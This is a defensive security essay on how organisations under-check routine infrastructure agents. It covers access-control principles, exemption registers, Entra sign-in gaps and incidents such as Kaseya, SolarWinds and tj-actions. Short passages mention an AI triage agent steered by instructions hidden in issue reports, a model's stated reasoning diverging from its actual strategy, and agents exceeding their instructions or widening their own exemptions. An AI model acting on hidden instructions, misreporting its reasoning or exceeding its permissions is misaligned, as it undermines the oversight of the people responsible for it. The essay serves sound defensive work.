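# Role-based trust as a blind spot in monitoring infrastructure agents

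## What it means to trust an agent by its role

Infrastructure agents are the programs, bots and AI systems that keep other computer systems running. They install updates, build and test software, collect logs, back up data, and sort incoming problem reports. Most of this work is dull and goes well, so people seldom look at it closely. This is an example of role-based trust, which means checking an actor's actions less because of the job it supposedly does. Role-based trust is risky with infrastructure agents because dull jobs often need powerful access, such as permission to read a database in order to back it up.

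### Four agents and what they can touch

At a company that sells software over the web, everyone who works on its systems has an account, a named identity to which the company attaches permissions. To use the account, a person presents a credential that only the rightful holder should have, such as a password or a cryptographic key. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants that identity access to certain information. A correct password authenticates the account's holder, but the account's permissions determine what the holder may read or change.

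A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Its credential is usually a key or token stored where the program can read it, since nobody is there to type a password.

The company keeps its source code in a shared repository. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the exact lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it while continuous integration (CI), an automated system, builds the software with the change and runs tests on it. If the tests pass and the colleague approves, someone merges the pull request, and the change becomes part of the code that customers eventually run.

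This imaginary company runs four infrastructure agents. One is a dependency-update bot, which checks for new versions of the outside packages the company's software uses. When it finds one, it opens a pull request that raises the version number. The bot needs permission to write to the repository, and every package it brings in contains code written by outsiders, which CI then runs.

The log collector runs on every server. It gathers the logs, the records that each program writes of its own activity, and sends them to a central store, where monitoring software checks them for signs of trouble. The monitoring software never receives any logs that the collector drops.

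Every night at two, the backup job copies the company's databases to off-site storage and deletes copies older than ninety days. It can therefore read every customer record and destroy the backups needed for recovery.

The triage agent is the only one of the four built on a language model. It reads the issues (bug reports and requests) that customers and strangers file, labels them, closes duplicates and passes urgent ones to an engineer. It also opens pull requests with fixes for small bugs.

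### What a role permits

Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles and then assign accounts to those roles, instead of attaching permissions to each account separately. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formally described the idea. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, the paper grew into the model that became an industry standard in 2004. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor may prescribe drugs, a pharmacist may dispense but not prescribe them, and no doctor can pass the right to prescribe on to a nurse.

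Let AR(s) be the active role of a subject s, RA(s) the set of roles s may use, and TA(r) the set of transactions role r allows. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it works on. A subject needs an active role to do anything, and that role must be in RA(s). The subject can carry out a transaction t only if t is in TA(AR(s)).

The "only if" makes the role a necessary condition for acting, but not a sufficient one. Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed this out, noting that a trainee may hold the Supervisor role and still face extra limits. So RBAC does not imply that a permitted action needs no further check.

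In their banking example, a teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor making a correction may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. The two tasks differ in the procedure each person runs and the values it writes to the log, which the permission leaves out. A coarse permission such as "read the customer database" likewise allows both a backup and a theft.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. RBAC can support the principle but doesn't guarantee it. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) warned that a security officer could configure roles that violate it. They also left the control of sequences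 of operations outside RBAC's scope. The backup job's role permits it to read databases and to write to outside storage, and those two steps can be enough to copy the customer table to a stranger's storage.

Complete mediation, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, requires the system to check authority at every access to every object. They were wary of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. Role-based trust is an extreme case of this, because somebody once judged the job harmless and that judgment stands for years.

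Separation of duties is the rule that no single actor may both make and approve a sensitive change. Ferraiolo and Kuhn used payments as the example. A static version bars anyone who can initiate payments from ever authorising them. A dynamic version lets one person hold both roles but never authorise a payment they initiated, so the system must check the person's identity as well as the role. A dependency-update bot that opens a pull request and merges it when the tests pass has made and approved the same change, unless CI counts as the second party. CI is a weak check here, because tests written to catch broken features are poor at catching hidden malicious code.

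Harm can also occur when no access rule is broken. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translated source code into machine code, had special permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

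Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for each file. A program in that position is called a confused deputy, and it can end up using its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks it. The triage agent runs the same risk whenever it reads a stranger's issue. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider language-model agents particularly susceptible, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

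Zero trust is a reaction to networks that checked people at the edge and then left them alone. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compared the older design to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving checks closer to each resource and evaluating each request on the assumption that an attacker is already inside. A device no longer gains trust from its network location or from being owned by the company. In *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, Vakulov (2026) extends the principle to roles, advising security teams to treat every agent as potentially compromised "regardless of its role or origin". Vakulov does not test this advice, but it follows easily from the assumption that an attacker is already inside.

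### From permission to trust

A role is a sound basis for deciding whether the backup job may read the customer database, because the job requires reading it. Role-based trust begins when someone concludes that, since backup jobs read databases, this account's reading of this database at this hour needs no attention. Permission to read the database does not justify monitoring the account less.

An agent's role does help predict what it will do. That is a good reason to change what reviewers check for, but a much weaker reason to stop checking. A backup job that has run at two every night for three years will probably run at two tonight, and a reviewer who knows this can safely ignore a lot. The same regularity makes a copy sent at noon to a new address easy to spot, but only if someone is still comparing the job's activity with its usual pattern.

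In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider what evidence is needed to rely on an agent. If a developer reviews a patch that fixes a failing test, the patch needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it does not. If an agent commits the same patch without review, correctness still matters, but the main concern becomes how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle error until it breaks something in use. The agent's consistency also matters, because it will make the next such decision unsupervised. Their framework is conceptual and they have not tried it on working teams, but the example seems right to suggest that an organisation that reviews less should ask for more evidence of other kinds. Under role-based trust, the organisation drops the review without asking for any other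 evidence.

### Four forms of reduced checking

Reduced checking takes four forms: skipped review, suppressed alerts, weaker authentication, and explanations accepted without proof. People adopt each for reasons worth considering.

Suppose the dependency-update bot opens forty pull requests a week, nearly all of which change one version number. An engineer who must approve every one will soon approve them unread. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests erode scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and how trust in automated output stops reviewers from keeping an independent grasp of the task. Delay is also risky, since an update left waiting may be the one that closes a known security hole. So the company lets the bot merge its own pull requests without review. Reid and colleagues agree that people need not see everything, but they sort by action. They would let automated policy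 handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human attention for those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. A company that exempts "the dependency bot" has sorted by actor instead, so the bot can add a package that nobody has seen before as freely as it changes a version number.

Monitors also come to trust agents by role. A nightly job that reads an entire database and sends it elsewhere looks much like data theft, so it triggers an alert every night. After an analyst has investigated these alerts for a week, someone adds an exception for the backup account. Security teams have more alerts than they have time to investigate, and where harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Leaving the rule unchanged would have trained the analysts to ignore it anyway. But the exception has a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder identified in access rules.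 A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that lists what to refuse tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. If the exception for the backup account is too broad, the only symptom is missing alerts.

Programs may authenticate with weaker checks than people do for a practical reason. A person logging in can confirm the attempt on a phone, a form of multi-factor authentication (a check that requires more than one proof of identity). A program running unattended cannot do this, so it presents a stored key, and anyone who copies the key can present it too. Rose and colleagues noted that a software agent may face a lower bar than a human for the same administrative task, and in 2020 they described how such agents should authenticate as an open issue. That justification has since become weaker. Reid and colleagues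 list service accounts shared among several parties as one way an organisation loses track of who is responsible for an action, and they hold that mature standards already exist to close such gaps.

The least visible concession is accepting an explanation without proof. A bot titles its pull request "routine version update", an agent logs its work as "scheduled maintenance", or a triage agent closes an issue and adds a paragraph on why it was a duplicate. Most of these explanations are true, and checking one may take longer than the original task did, but in each case the actor under review wrote the evidence. AI agents add a further difficulty. Reid and colleagues observe that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from the strategy it acts on, even though that reasoning remains one of the best tools for spotting misbehaviour.

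One account can end up with all four concessions without anyone deciding that it should. At the imaginary company, the platform team issues the backup job's key, the security team silences its alerts, and the database team accepts "scheduled backup" as the reason for any heavy read. Each team has made one reasonable exception and assumes that the others are still monitoring the job.

### How a routine agent comes to do harm

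An outsider may take over the agent. The real program still runs on its usual machine with its usual credentials, but the outsider controls what it does, either by altering its code or settings or by feeding it input that changes its behaviour. Examples include an AI agent steered by instructions hidden in an issue report and a confused deputy acting on a malicious request.

An attacker may also impersonate the agent by copying its key and using the same account from somewhere else, while the agent carries on as before. Rose and colleagues noted that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, or steal its credentials and act in its name.

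An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or acting against its instructions. For example, a backup script with a wrong date might delete the copies it should keep, or an AI agent told only to label issues might also edit the code. Government guidance now treats this as a separate danger. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released joint advice on AI agents in May. The summary on NCSC-NZ's page, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, lists risks arising from agents' behaviour alongside threats and vulnerabilities.

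The distinction between impersonation, takeover and mistake matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Stronger authentication makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't help against a mistake or against a takeover, in which the real agent authenticates correctly and then does the attacker's work. Searching the agent's code for tampering will not reveal a stolen key. Requiring a second party to approve deletions could stop all three, but it would bring back the delay that led people to remove such approvals. All three can also look alike in the logs, because each can appear as a backup account reading a database, which is normal activity for that account.

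### When the agent chooses its own steps

Much of the case for trusting routine agents comes from a time when fixed scripts did routine work. An engineer can read a backup script before it runs and compare tonight's run with last night's. But even a fixed script fixes only the steps. A dependency-update bot, for example, brings in different code each time it runs the same procedure.

An AI agent also has no fixed steps. Reid and colleagues define such an agent as one that plans how to make progress, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. The role of "triage agent" therefore describes a goal, and the agent may take different routes to it for two nearly identical issues. Past good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave, because the next run may not resemble the earlier ones. Approving the agent in advance is also harder. Reid and colleagues point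 out that risk assessors normally sign off a list of activities, and nobody can write that list for a broadly scoped agent.

Spare permissions also become more dangerous. A scripted backup job can do only what its account allows and its script specifies. The script is usually much more restrictive, so excess permissions go unused unless someone takes over or impersonates the job. The triage agent has written instructions instead of a script, and it may misread them. The next firm limit is its account, so any permission granted for convenience is available on every run.

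Agents also pass work to one another. If the triage agent labels an issue "minor" and a coding agent then writes the fix, an engineer who glances at the result relies on a label that nobody checked. V and colleagues call this propagated trust, and observe that an assumption that was harmless during discussion starts to matter once other agents build on it.

One remedy is to give the agent less to decide. Reid and colleagues suggest asking first whether a fixed workflow, with a language model filling in certain steps, would do the job. Vakulov would let an agent analyse test results but leave the final decision to deploy with a person. In their joint guidance, as reported by TechInformed, the six agencies tell organisations to start agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is sensible but easy to misapply, since most people would call sorting bug reports low-risk from the name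 alone. At the imaginary company, the agent that sorts them reads text from strangers and can open pull requests against the code that customers run.

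## Finding where routine agents are excused from checks

Three teams at the imaginary company each made an exception for the backup job. A register of exemptions would have listed them together. An exemption is any rule, setting or habit that lets an actor skip a check others must pass, and the register records a reason, an owner and an expiry date for each one. To build the register, a team lists every identity that belongs to software, then searches five places for checks those identities skip: sign-in policy, malware-scanner exclusions, alert rules, merge and deployment rules, and audit-log settings.

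### Listing the agents and their owners

The list should come from exported settings, because people forget accounts they set up years ago. The company can export service accounts, keys and installed bots from its account directory, cloud provider, code repository and CI system. It can then check sign-in logs for accounts the exports missed. If an account signed in last month but isn't in any of the exports, some program is still using it.

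Each identity needs an owner, a person who can explain what the agent does and would notice if it stopped. Human accounts usually have one already, because a manager requests them and the personnel department reports departures. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes service accounts created for a three-month project that still have administrative rights three years later. It also reports that most organisations leave service accounts out of access reviews, by design or by omission. It advises looking for accounts whose credentials nobody has replaced in more than ninety days and identifying those with no documented owner.

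The same article reports 45 machine identities for every human one in cloud environments, but gives no source or method. Ratios like this are weak evidence. Many come from firms that sell tools for managing machine identities and benefit from a high figure. The total also depends on definitions, since a server that exists for ten minutes, with its own certificate and key, could count as one identity, three or none. Even with a sound average, a company would not know how many of its own accounts lack an owner.

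### Sign-in policy

Many companies manage accounts through Microsoft's Entra service. Its sign-in rules, called Conditional Access, can require multi-factor authentication or block a sign-in from an unfamiliar place. Software signs in to Entra as a service principal, an application's identity within one organisation's directory. A managed identity is a service principal whose credential Microsoft's Azure cloud issues and renews, so developers don't have to store a key.

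Microsoft notes in its instructions for requiring multi-factor authentication that Conditional Access policies written for users do not block calls by service principals. A company may therefore believe it has imposed the requirement on everyone when its policy does not cover a backup job that runs as a service principal.

Microsoft offers a separate kind of policy for software. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities*, it applies to service principals that the organisation has registered in its own directory and that work only there. It does not cover managed identities, third-party services or applications that serve several organisations. It can only block access, based on a sign-in's location or signs of risk. Creating or changing such a policy requires a premium licence.

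An administrator can put an agent's service principal in a group and assign a policy to that group, but Entra will not enforce the policy on the service principal. The administrator has to assign the policy directly to the service principal. Someone who checks only group membership will wrongly conclude that the policy covers the agent.

Microsoft advises organisations that use service accounts in scripts to replace them with managed identities. This removes the stored key, but it also takes the agent outside the sign-in policy. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a page of project notes, calls this a significant gap for software built on Azure. The official documentation suggests access reviews instead, in which someone periodically confirms that an identity still needs its permissions. A review can find an account that is no longer needed, but it cannot block a suspicious sign-in as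 it happens. Switching is probably still worthwhile for most agents, as long as the register records that the sign-in policy no longer covers them.

Entra now has two more identity types for AI agents. Agent identities resemble service principals, and agent users behave more like people. In January 2026 a post on Microsoft Tech Community described the Conditional Access controls for agent identities as very limited. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* warns that a policy covering one type does not protect the other.

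Some exemptions are explicit. In 2026, *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's instructions, recorded a recommendation to exclude all service accounts from a policy that makes users accept terms of use. The exclusion is reasonable because a program cannot accept terms, but it becomes a problem if an administrator creates a "service accounts" group for it and then excludes that group from every other policy.

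Most of the gaps in this section exist because the policy never applied to the agent, so they would not appear in any list of exclusions. The person building the register should work out which identities each policy covers and record the rest as exempt from it.

### Malware scanners, Kaseya and SolarWinds

Antivirus software inspects files as programs write and open them, which can slow or break programs that handle many files. Commvault's *Antivirus Exclusions for Windows* requires users of its backup software to exclude certain folders from scanning, partly because a scanner might lock files that a backup is generating. Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows* similarly warns that scanning can corrupt some of Windows' own security databases. These are good reasons for exclusions, but the exclusions can leave a folder unscanned even though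 a program with powerful permissions regularly puts new files there.

Kaseya's VSA software lets IT service providers manage their customers' computers remotely. An agent on each computer carries out instructions from a central server. In July 2021, criminals using the REvil ransomware exploited a flaw in VSA servers and sent the agents a malicious update. *Independence Day* (2021), by the security company Sophos, explains that Kaseya required customers to exclude the agent's working folder from antivirus scans. The update arrived in that folder, so scanners did not check the program that installed the ransomware. Sophos found evidence that the attack had affected more than 70 service providers and, through them, more than 350 other organisations. Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps* lists the working folder among the exclusions the agent needs to function properly.

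The exclusions clearly mattered, but the attack could still be stopped. Several security products detected the ransomware, and one from Sophos could block the encryption of files anywhere on a protected drive, regardless of which folders the customer had excluded. Sophos had a commercial interest in mentioning its product, but the reasoning is sound. Customers had trusted a folder because of the agent that normally used it. Scanning that folder could have exposed the installer, and monitoring changes to customers' files could have exposed the attack even without the scan. The attackers also evaded and disabled protection in other ways, so removing the exclusions would not necessarily have saved every victim.

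SolarWinds is a less clear case. Its Orion software monitors networks, and in 2020 intruders hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in updates released between March and June. The intruders reportedly reached email at the US Treasury and Commerce departments. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that a SolarWinds support page warned that its products might not work properly unless customers exempted the products' folders from antivirus scans. The article suggested that this advice may have helped the backdoor go undetected.

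The exclusion may not have made much difference at first. The file carried SolarWinds' digital signature, which identified it as genuine. FireEye, the security firm that exposed the attack, found that the backdoor could stay dormant for up to two weeks, looked for antivirus tools and disguised its traffic as Orion's. Microsoft released its detections for the malicious files only on 13 December 2020. Before then, a scanner that relied on recognising known malware would probably have passed the file even without an exclusion.

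The exclusions mattered more once scanners could detect the file, because a scanner would still skip the folder containing it. JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, carried advice that customers should remove the antivirus exemptions for Orion's folders and then scan their systems.

In a January 2025 revision of *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018), SolarWinds now describes exclusions as unnecessary and tells organisations to assess files before excluding them. A customer who added the exclusion in 2019 and never revisited it is relying on advice SolarWinds has withdrawn. An expiry date on the exclusion gives someone a reason to check the vendor's current page.

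### Alert, merge and audit-log rules

Alert rules determine which detections reach an analyst or trigger a response. The SolarWinds clean-up gives an example of a justified exemption. On 16 December 2020, Microsoft's antivirus was due to start blocking the malicious Orion files, even while Orion was running. For customers who could not accept the interruption, Microsoft described a temporary rule that allowed only this named threat. It also let them exclude the whole Orion folder, but warned them to undo that as soon as they had clean files, because the antivirus would also ignore anything a future attacker put there.

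The security team has the same choice with the backup job. The team could suppress an alert only when the job reads the usual database at the usual hour and writes to the usual storage, instead of suppressing every alert from the job's account.

Merge and deployment rules determine who must approve a change before it joins the code or reaches customers. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four AI coding tools. GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, and another tool requires a person to step in when its agent tries to merge in automatic mode. A third only advises human review. Cursor documents a product in which an agent can approve pull requests below a risk threshold the customer sets.

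Cursor's product will not approve a request if an enabled review tool has found something that needs human attention. When a request changes the approval policy itself, the product applies the old version or requires human review, which makes it harder for an agent to widen its own exemption. But the approval looks the same in the repository whether a person or the agent made the decision, so someone building a register should look at the approval settings as well as the history of approvals. An exemption for a named bot also depends on the platform correctly identifying that bot. Farrag and Saber studied documentation, so their work does not show how many organisations let agents approve code.

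Audit-log settings determine which actions leave a record. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, reports that the intruders changed these settings to stop systems from collecting audit logs. No administrator had approved that gap, so a register built from approvals would have missed it. The company should therefore regularly compare the register with the settings in force and investigate any difference.

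### A sample register

The imaginary company's register might look like this in December 2026.

| Agent | Place | Exemption | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup job | Sign-in policy | Uses a managed identity, which the location policy does not cover | Avoids a stored key | Platform lead | 31 March 2027 |
| Backup job | Alert rule | No alert for its usual database read and copy between 2 and 4 a.m. | False alarm every night | Security operations lead | 28 February 2027 |
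| Backup job | Malware scanner | Scanner skips its working folder | Vendor warns that scans can lock backup files | Platform lead | 31 January 2027 |
| Dependency-update bot | Merge rule | Merges without human approval if only a version number changes and tests pass | Forty requests a week | Head of engineering | 31 March 2027 |
| Log collector | Audit-log settings | No record of its own reads of log files | Each record would cause another read | Infrastructure lead | 30 June 2027 |
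| Triage agent | Sign-in policy | No multi-factor check | Runs unattended | Support engineering lead | 31 January 2027 |

The real register would list a person's name beside each job title. The backup job has three rows with two owners, so each owner can now see what the other has allowed.

The dependency-update bot still needs approval to add a new package, but its narrow exemption can still be unsafe. Changing one version number can bring in thousands of lines of outside code, and the head of engineering accepts that risk by owning the exemption.

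Ideally, each exemption ends automatically on its expiry date unless the owner renews it. For some agents that would be dangerous. If the scanner exclusion expires and the next backup fails, the company may not find out until it needs the backup. For these agents, the expiry date can instead trigger a review in which someone other than the owner decides whether to renew the exemption.

### Whether people really check routine agents less

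Vendors' documentation shows that products permit, and sometimes require, exemptions for routine software, but not how closely people check that software in practice. The most useful data on this come from studies of open-source projects, where researchers can see who commented on a pull request and who merged it. These studies cover AI coding agents, which overlap only partly with infrastructure agents.

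*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 agent-written pull requests that developers had accepted. Of these, 1,501 (22%) had review comments. In about 93% of the accepted requests, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result. Within that group, a project's most experienced contributors merged 11.2% of requests without running any CI check, compared with 19.1% for other developers.

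This looks like light checking, but the study has no comparison group of pull requests written by people. It also counted comments attached to the code, so a reviewer who read every line and approved without commenting would not appear in that count.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents and inspected 364 merged ones by hand. In 79.1% of these, they found no sign that a reviewer had prompted a revision or added a correction. Reviewers had visibly contributed in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear. A merge without changes could mean that the reviewer was careless or that the code was good. The researchers also excluded 1,249 requests on which no person had commented. That made sense for a study of how people reach decisions, but those requests were the most likely to have escaped human review.

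Comparisons with human work point against the premise that routine agents are excused from checks. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced the AIDev dataset and compared 7,122 agent pull requests with about 6,600 by people in the same popular projects. They found that 75.3% of the human requests had no explicit review, compared with 58.2% of the agents'. Review bots account for part of the difference, but people working without bots also reviewed a larger share of the agents' requests (21.8%) than of the human ones (14.7%).

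Projects also accepted agents' work less often, at rates of 38.2% to 65.3% for the five agents compared with 76.8% for people. Older, simpler bots did not get automatic approval either. Farrag and Saber cite an earlier study in which JavaScript projects accepted 65% of the security updates proposed by Dependabot, a dependency-update bot.

A project's acceptance rate is a poor measure of scrutiny, because a project can reject many requests without inspecting them closely. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Developers closed another 31.2% for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and left no visible reason for the rest.

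Merge times give mixed evidence on whether agents' code is reviewed less carefully. In the AIDev comparison, accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex took a median of 18 minutes from opening to merging, against 3.9 hours for people's, which led Li and colleagues to question how thorough the reviews were. But accepted pull requests from GitHub's Copilot took 17.2 hours.

These studies provide little evidence about infrastructure roles. Build and CI changes made up 2.7% of Codex's pull requests in AIDev, compared with 10.8% of people's. The data also come from 2025, when the agents were new and much weaker than today's, so reviewers had reason to be wary. A backup job that has worked for three years has a very different reputation. A pull request also at least creates an occasion for review, but there may be none when a program reads a database or signs in at night.

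Documentation is the closest thing to a case of role-based trust in these data, since it is dull work with little risk of breaking anything. Projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have more confidence in agents for this work, but language models are also good at writing documentation, which could explain the higher rate.

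The claim that reviewers go easier on routine agents is plausible but unproven, and the evidence from code review leans against it. The evidence that sign-in rules and malware scanners exempt these agents is much stronger, because the exemptions are in the vendors' own instructions. A company still needs its register to know which exemptions it has adopted.

### Signs that a register has failed

An exemption without an owner or an end date is the clearest warning sign. Listing an owner who has left the company is no better than listing no one, and listing a team is only slightly better, since each member can assume that someone else is responsible.

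An exemption can also have a recent renewal date without having been properly reviewed. If one person renewed forty exemptions on the same afternoon, with the same reasons as last year, they probably did not check whether the reasons still held. An exemption justified as a "vendor requirement" needs a link to the vendor's current instructions. Vendors can withdraw their advice, as SolarWinds did, and without the link the company may keep following it.

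Some exemptions are much broader than the reasons for them. A locked backup file may justify excluding that type of file, but not excluding every program in the folder. Software can't accept terms of use, but that is no reason to excuse it from location checks.

The register may also not match the live settings. A few unexpected exclusions are normal in the first comparison, and finding them is one of its purposes. If the same exclusions are still there and still unexplained three months later, nobody is acting on the results.

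An unattended agent with no recorded exemptions is also suspicious. It cannot answer a multi-factor authentication prompt, so if the company requires everyone else to answer one, the agent has at least one unrecorded exemption.

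## Confirming who is behind each recorded action

The imaginary company lets its dependency-update bot merge version changes without human approval. That exemption makes sense only if the company can tell the bot's pull requests from everyone else's. An attacker who can impersonate the bot gets the exemption too, and so does an employee who uses the bot's account to save time.

### Four identities behind one log entry

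Suppose the repository shows a change by "dependency-bot", with an approval from the head of engineering. That entry involves at least four identities, and they may not match.

Git is software that stores saved changes, called commits, each with a message, a date and an author. Whoever creates a commit supplies the name and email address displayed for its author, and Git accepts any text for both.

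When someone uploads a commit or approves a pull request, GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, records the account whose credential it accepted. The account is better evidence than the displayed author because GitHub itself records it, but anyone who holds the credential can use the account.

The process is the program that presented the credential. It could be the bot's real code on its usual server, an AI agent on somebody's laptop, or an attacker's script. The code repository rarely shows which, so an investigator has to check the logs of the machine involved, network records or an agent's saved transcripts.

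The decider is the person or agent whose judgment led to the action. If the head of engineering tells an agent to approve any code that looks fine, the agent is the decider because it judges the code. The approval still comes from the head of engineering's account, and GitHub has no field for recording the decider.

### The tj-actions compromise

A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that a project can add to its CI. The Action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a change touched, and over 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025. That month an attacker altered it to write the credentials available to CI to the build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

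Gil, Hahami and colleagues (2025) traced the attack in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java code, put a personal access token into one project's CI. Such a token lets a program act with its owner's permissions. The attacker stole the token in December and used it in March to reach another SpotBugs repository, which held the token of a maintainer who also worked on the reviewdog project. With that second token, the attacker altered a reviewdog Action. The altered Action ran inside the CI of tj-actions and exposed the token of the tj-actions bot account.

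The attacker seems to have been targeting the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 14 March the attacker obtained write access to one of Coinbase's open-source projects, and less than two hours later attacked everyone else who used the Action. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack did it no damage.

Projects usually refer to an Action by a tag, a readable label such as "v35" that points to one commit. Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that the compromise took place at 16:57 UTC and affected all 361 tagged versions, which then pointed to a single malicious commit. A project that used any of those tags ran the attacker's code at its next build, even though nobody on the project had changed anything.

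The malicious commit looked routine. Its displayed author was renovate[bot], the name of a popular dependency-update bot, and its title was "chore(deps): lock file maintenance (#2460)". A lock file lists the exact version of every outside package a project uses, and bots often update these files.

Two accounts differ on what this disguise achieved. Gil and colleagues write that the attacker added the commit to a genuine pull request from the Renovate bot, which the project's settings merged automatically. If so, an exemption for a routine bot let the malicious code into the project.

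Renovate's author gave a different account in *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, a Hacker News discussion, writing partly from memory because GitHub had taken the repository down. In this account, the malicious commit was an orphan, a commit that belonged to no branch in the repository. The author said that the attacker had imitated the latest real Renovate commit only to make the malicious one harder to notice, and that nobody had to accept a pull request.

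The explanation that the commit was orphaned has more support. In *Harden-Runner detection*, Sharma (2025) reported the findings of StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, and also concluded that the attacker had created the commit outside the repository. Snyk's *Reconstructing the TJ Actions Changed Files GitHub Actions Compromise* (2025) also describes an orphaned commit, but it is weaker support because Snyk drew on the same forum comment and mistook its writer for the maintainer of tj-actions. Imitation would also explain the "#2460" in the commit's title. GitHub often adds a pull request's number to the title when merging it, so a copied title would include a number even if the malicious commit had never been in a pull request. Gil and colleagues themselves found an earlier malicious commit in the same project that belonged to no branch and carried another bot's name.

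If the commit was an orphan, the merge exemption did not fail, and the false name only made the commit less noticeable in the history. Either way, the attacker needed the stolen token, and the moved tags delivered the code to other projects.

GitHub marked the commit "Unverified", which could have exposed it because the real Renovate bot signs its commits, but Renovate's author conceded that most people don't look at the mark. Comparing the tags with earlier copies would also have shown that they had moved, though GitHub's audit log did not record tag changes for organisations on its free plan. StepSecurity detected the attack from network traffic, so it didn't need to know who had written the commit. Its software keeps a list of the network addresses that a project's CI normally contacts, and it raised an alert when a new one appeared.

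GitHub removed the Action the next day and restored a clean version eight hours later. The Record, a security news site, reported that the security firm Wiz had found dozens of affected repositories, some belonging to large companies, and that the leaked secrets included working keys to Amazon's cloud.

Meanwhile, the real Renovate bot, which proposes dependency updates in many other projects, had begun proposing the attacker's malicious commit. Some projects merged its updates automatically. According to a reply in the Hacker News discussion, one of them appeared to be maven-lockfile, a tool for pinning dependencies to exact versions. In these projects the displayed author, the account and the process were all genuine. No identity check would have caught the problem, because the trusted bot was delivering someone else's code.

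### Other false bots

*Surprise*, a report by the security company Checkmarx, describes an earlier attack in which attackers imitated Dependabot, GitHub's dependency-update bot. In July 2023, commits that seemed to come from Dependabot but contained code that stole credentials appeared in hundreds of GitHub repositories. Some victims confirmed to Checkmarx that the attackers had used their stolen personal access tokens.

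Here too, sources differ on whether the disguise fooled a reviewer. CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, states that maintainers merged the false commits. It adds that the attackers used stolen tokens to upload commits directly, which would not have required a reviewer's approval. Checkmarx, which spoke to victims, mentions only the tokens, so direct upload is better supported. The Dependabot name could still have delayed discovery. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords* thought the attackers were counting on developers not to check what Dependabot had changed.

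Checkmarx noted that most GitHub users had no way to see how someone was using a personal access token, so the token owners had little chance of spotting the misuse from their own records.

The trick also works with a generic bot name. In May 2026, a campaign called Megalodon put malicious commits into over 5,500 repositories, according to TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack*. The commits listed their author as "build-bot", which describes a role rather than a particular product.

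### Why the last actor's name is not enough

Some projects exempt a bot in their automation. For example, a rule might merge any pull request that lists Dependabot as the "actor" on GitHub. Checking the actor is safer than trusting the displayed author, because GitHub fills in the actor from the account that took the action, but it does not prove that Dependabot wrote the change.

zizmor's *Audit Rules*, the manual for a tool that finds security mistakes in GitHub automation, explains why. The actor is the last account to do something to the pull request. A pull request can therefore contain a stranger's code and still have Dependabot as its actor, if the bot was the last to touch it. SonarSource, which makes code-analysis software, warns of the same gap between whoever triggered an event and whoever wrote the code. BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* applies Hardy's term to the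 bot, whose good name ends up authorising a change it did not make.

The tools' manuals suggest checking which account created the pull request. The corrected examples from zizmor and BoostSecurity also require the branch to be in the project's own repository. This excludes forks, which are copies of the repository that outsiders control.

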